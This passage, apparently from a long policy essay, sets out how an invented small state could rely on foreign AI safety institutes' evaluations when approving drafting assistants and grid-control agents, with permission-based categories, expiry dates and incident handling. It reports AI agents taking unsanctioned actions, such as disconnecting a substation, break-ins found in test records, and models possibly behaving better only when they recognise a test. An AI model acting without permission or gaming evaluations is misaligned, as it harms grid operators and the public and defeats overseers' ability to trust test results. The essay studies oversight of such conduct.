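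The state can offer a partner its engineers' knowledge of how the old equipment behaves and its local-language records of real faults. Neighbours with similar grids could also contribute. Four southern African countries, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, began assessing medicines together in a scheme called ZAZIBONA. Its conclusions are recommendations, and each country still makes its own decision. A regional test of grid agents could work the same way if at least one participant or contractor knew how to run it safely.

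Delay makes sense if the ministry can say what evidence it expects, from whom and by when. If the $10 million is a year's benefit, waiting six months would cost up to $5 million. The evidence may also be out of date when it arrives. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded very differently to the same line in a prompt, so a report on version B might be of little use if the supplier had moved on to version C.

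Refusal requires no testing skills and is the right choice when the possible loss is large enough. But the ministry gives up the benefit of an agent that would probably have worked. If it refused everything, the engineers would also get no experience with such systems, and the ministry would be no better prepared for the next request.

Narrower permissions are the most robust choice in the table. They bring a smaller gain than a successful joint test, but the gain remains when the foreign evaluation is poor or the model hides its flaws. They also reduce local work. A second test of the limited agent would cost $0.5 million and save only about $0.2 million, so the ministry could use the second level of reliance, which its staff can manage.

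The figures assume the limits work. The operator would need a one-way connection or something equally strong, because version B can probably find and exploit software flaws. Engineers might also start approving recommendations without reading them, especially after months without a mistake. The operator could check for this by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation and recording whether anyone rejects it.

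On this evidence, the ministry should refuse the full agent for now but allow a version that can only read data and make recommendations, if the operator can enforce those limits. Meanwhile, the ministry can look for partners for a joint test, which could draw on the agent's record on live data.

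## Applying the same rules to every case and reviewing them

The next applicant cannot tell from two careful decisions what to expect. A water company that wants an agent like the grid operator's would have to guess what evidence to bring, and a minister with a favourite supplier could ask for an exception. WHO's principle of consistency is meant to prevent both problems. WHO wants regulators to establish reliance for "specific, well-defined categories of products and processes" and to treat products in the same category alike, so that outsiders can predict their decisions.

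The principle suits AI as it stands, but the state has to invent the categories, because one general-purpose model can serve almost any use.

### Choosing the categories

Four characteristics could separate one case from another:

- **Use.** This is easy to understand but too loose by itself. The tax office's assistant writes letters whether or not an official reads them first, and the risk is very different.
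- **Permissions.** What a system can do without a person's approval is the best basis, because the state can check it and it does not change when a supplier releases a new model.
- **Capability level.** This matters for dangerous abilities but goes out of date quickly. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
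- **Hosted or downloadable weights.** An operator can keep a downloaded model unchanged and verify its files. With a hosted model, the operator depends on the supplier's word.

Combining three uses, three sets of permissions, two capability levels and two kinds of hosting would produce 36 categories, too many for six officials. The officials could instead define the categories by permissions and by how critical the connected system is, and use the other characteristics to decide what to check.

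Categorizing models by the developer's nationality would breach the principle in most cases. The state would treat a Chinese and an American model differently even if they had the same permissions and test results. IMDRF similarly warns device regulators against accepting a foreign authority's documents only for devices made in that authority's country.

A supplier's nationality can still point to a real risk, for example that its government could order it to cut off foreign customers or hand over their data. The state should then write that risk into the rule as a condition. The condition would cover American suppliers as well as Chinese ones, since the US government's June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. It would matter much less for a model from either country that ran on the grid operator's own computers.

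### A one-page rule

The invented state could publish the following table. "Listed" refers to the state's published list of institutes, and the levels of reliance follow from the earlier comparison of risks.

| Category | Accepted institutes | Checks required | Level of reliance | Expiry | Events that reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting: a person checks every output and the model has no tools | Any listed institute, for warnings; none needed for accuracy | Version record; a hundred local cases, ten with hidden instructions | Confirmation of applicability | 12 months | A new version fails the repeat test; a serious error gets past staff; confidential data leak |
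| Advice: the model reads data from a critical system but cannot send commands | One listed for agent behaviour | Inspection of the one-way connection; diagnosis of past faults; planted wrong recommendations | Confirmation of applicability | 6 months | Any new version; a way around the connection; engineers accept a planted error |
| Limited action: on an ordinary system, or on a critical one if a person approves each step | One listed for agent behaviour, with a report on this version | Records of the test runs; trial on a copy of the system; practice shutdown | Abridged assessment | 6 months | Any new version or permission; an unsanctioned action by this model anywhere |
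| Unsupervised action on a critical system | Two listed for agent behaviour, using different tests | Joint test of this version in the local language; a good record in advice and limited action | Joint assessment | 12 months | As for limited action; either institute withdraws its finding |

Officials would place each system in the strictest category that applies to any of its permissions. They could add checks in a particular case if they gave reasons, but could relax checks only by changing the published rule for everyone. While they reviewed a reopened decision, drafting and advice could normally continue. An agent on a critical system would go back to reading and recommending, and any other agent would stop acting. The same rules would apply if a permission expired without renewal.

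WHO gives reliance more weight in a public health emergency, to speed up access to medicines. In an emergency, the AI rule should speed up restrictions but not permissions. After a storm, the grid operator might ask to let the agent restore power without approval, but that is when its engineers would have the least time to notice a mistake.

### The two decisions under the rule

The tax office's request falls in the drafting category. If version B passes the test of a hundred letters, the office can sign for a year. A hospital that wanted the same assistant for appointment letters would face the same checks, run on its own letters. If the tax office later wanted the assistant to send letters without review, the system would move to the limited action category and need a foreign report on the exact version.

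The ministry must refuse the grid operator's request for unsupervised action because the operator has no joint test, no record with a less powerful agent and no report on version B. The ministry can offer the advice category for six months if the institute that did the 60 runs is on the list for agent behaviour and the operator passes the other checks. The water company would get the same answer, and could have worked it out from the table before applying.

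### When a new version appears

Under WHO's life-cycle approach, a regulator that relied on a foreign assessment for the first approval should also rely on foreign assessments for later changes, provided the product is still the same. Otherwise the two countries may accept different changes and gradually end up with different products. Drug companies also favour this approach, and IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post-approval changes* (2025) treats both stages together.

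With AI, the foreign institute may never examine the change. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had bypassed the testers, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A state with a UK report on Mythos 5 would have had no UK opinion on the update. Because the rule has to work without a new report, it lets drafting continue after a successful repeat test but stops an agent from acting.

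Officials should compare each update with the version they first approved as well as with the previous one. Five updates that each added one percentage point to the rate of serious errors could raise it from 1 to 6 per cent. A test of a hundred letters would probably miss each one-point increase but might well reveal the total increase of five points.

### When an institute loses its access or mandate

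By September 2026 the UK institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident, and it was losing early access to American models. OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on 22 September. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) had already described British fears that only Washington would review frontier models.

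The institute resumed most of its testing around 1 October. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A state that had removed the institute from its list in September would have had to put it back within weeks.

The officials can keep using an institute's earlier findings until they expire, even if the institute loses access, because the loss does not make those findings wrong. They should not extend the findings to untested model versions, and they should look for another institute if access has not returned after three months. An institute that loses its mandate may have nobody left to correct its reports, so the officials should not renew a decision that depends on them.

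Evidence that a government or developer had altered an institute's findings would be more serious, because it would also cast doubt on the institute's past reports. The officials would have to reopen every decision based on those reports, so they need a register of which decisions used which report. For unsupervised action, they should also check that no single government could cut off both institutes.

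### When two institutes disagree

Suppose two institutes each test the same version 60 times, and one sees no unsanctioned action while the other sees two. These results hardly disagree, because if the true rate were the same in both tests, both events would fall in the same institute's runs about half the time. The combined result is two events in 120 runs, with an upper limit of about 5.2 per cent. That is close to the 4.9 per cent limit from 60 runs with no such action, although the officials would now know that the rate is not zero.

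Anthropic describes nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. Suppose one test of a model had that result and another test of the same model had 60 clean runs. If the true rate were the same in both tests and the runs were independent, all nine events would fall in the group of 43 by chance only about once in 4,500 times. The Mythos 5 runs were not independent, so the real odds would be less extreme, but the officials should still look for a difference in the version, filters, tools or tasks.

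If they find such a difference, they should use the result from the test closer to the planned use. If they find none, they should apply the worse finding to any agent that can act. Because that finding may be a false alarm, they should also send both institutes their questions and reconsider within, say, 60 days. For drafting, they can usually settle the matter using their own letters.

Testers may also agree on what happened but disagree about why, as the UK institute and Anthropic did over Mythos 5. Newer models may behave better only because they recognise the test, so their permissions should stay as they are until observation in real use rules that out.

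### When an incident contradicts a clean report

If a neighbouring country's agent, also running version B, disconnects a substation without permission, the officials should restrict every agent in their register that runs version B. They should then find out whether the foreign finding was wrong or they had applied it too broadly.

One incident after 60 clean runs is not very surprising and is not by itself a reason to stop trusting the institute. But if the test covered the same tools and the same kind of task, the officials should ask the institute to recheck its records. Before the agent acts again, somebody should identify the cause and show that the fault no longer occurs under the same conditions.

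Information about incidents may become easier to obtain. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. The state could ask in its contracts for a copy of any such report about a model it uses.

IMDRF also advises regulators to decide in advance whether a product withdrawn abroad remains eligible for reliance, and whether the reason for withdrawal matters. The reason should matter for AI, because a state should stop an agent at once if it was withdrawn for a safety fault, but a commercial withdrawal is not evidence about safety. If nobody gives a reason, as in June 2026, the state should assume a safety fault until it learns more.

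### Measuring whether reliance works

WHO encourages regulators to measure the effects of reliance. Its suggestions include costs saved, the number of products reaching the market, time to market, and staff moved to higher-risk work. These all measure efficiency, and a state could do well on them while relying on bad evaluations, so the invented state also needs to measure mistakes.

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
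|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Working days from request to signed answer, including refusals | Officials can save time by skipping checks |
| Use of staff time | Days spent on each category | More days on the grid may only mean slower work |
| Findings later overturned | Foreign findings that later evidence contradicted, as a share of those somebody rechecked | The number stays at zero if nobody rechecks |
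| Incidents missed | Harmful events that a report should have warned about | Some events come to light late |
| Time to suspend | Time from a warning until the agent stops, in real cases and drills | Staff may know about a drill beforehand |

The officials should count missed incidents again after a year. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records happened in January 2026, but staff did not discover it until August, so a count at the end of July would have left it out.

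A small state will also have very few cases. If it rechecked ten independent findings in a year and overturned none, the true rate of overturned findings could still be as high as 26 per cent. If four states pooled 40 such findings and none were overturned, that upper limit could fall to about 7 per cent. WHO encourages regulators to share their experience, and a small state would gain from doing so even if its neighbours had no testing institutes.

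### Correcting the rule

IMDRF advises regulators to set up a management system when they start a reliance programme. They monitor the process and its results, collect feedback, and check that their reference authorities are still suitable. They also record where and why their decisions differ from the reference authorities' decisions. An AI institute usually makes no decision to compare, so the six officials would compare test results instead.

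In IMDRF's example of a correction, regulator A relies on regulator B's emergency authorisations of medical devices, but asks manufacturers for extra information about production because B does not require it. Two years later, B begins to require more of this information. A compares the requirements again, finds them similar enough and drops its own request.

The invented state should likewise be able to remove checks as well as add them. For example, if a reference institute began stating in every report whether its conclusions depended on withheld material, the officials could stop asking for that information.

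A trial would reveal some faults early. Device regulators piloted their shared audit programme from 2014 to 2016, before its final approval, and used the results to find weaknesses. Six officials could try the rule on drafting assistants for six months, with the ban on unsupervised agents in force from the first day.

### Whether fixed categories age too fast

Critics could object that AI changes too quickly for any published category to stay current. Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 by about two months, and in that time the share of audit records affected by test awareness rose from 35 to 43 per cent, according to figures cheema cites. A rule that treated the two versions as the same product would have been out of date before its first review.

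This is a good argument against categories based on product names or capability, but a much weaker one against categories based on permissions, because a system either can or cannot send a command to the grid without approval, however capable the model becomes. Expiry dates and reopening events let the officials respond to new evidence without rewriting the rule, and suppliers know in advance what will trigger a review. Without a published rule, the officials would still have to reconsider each version, but nobody could predict how.

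The reviews could take up much of the officials' time. If 20 offices used drafting assistants and each annual renewal took two officials two to four weeks, renewals would need 80 to 160 weeks of work a year, out of the roughly 270 that six people have between them. The officials should therefore check each version once for all offices and let each office run its own repeat test. IMDRF suggests a comparable approach, in which regulators consider groups of similar devices together.

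Unsupervised action is harder to fit into the rule. A joint test could take six months to a year, and by then the supplier may have replaced the version under test. The operator would need a supplier willing to keep one version unchanged throughout the test and the following year of permission, and few suppliers of hosted models are likely to do that for a small customer. The operator could keep a downloaded model unchanged itself, but would then miss the developer's later improvements. For now, the rule would in practice prohibit unsupervised agents on critical systems, and the ministry should tell applicants so before they spend money on a test.
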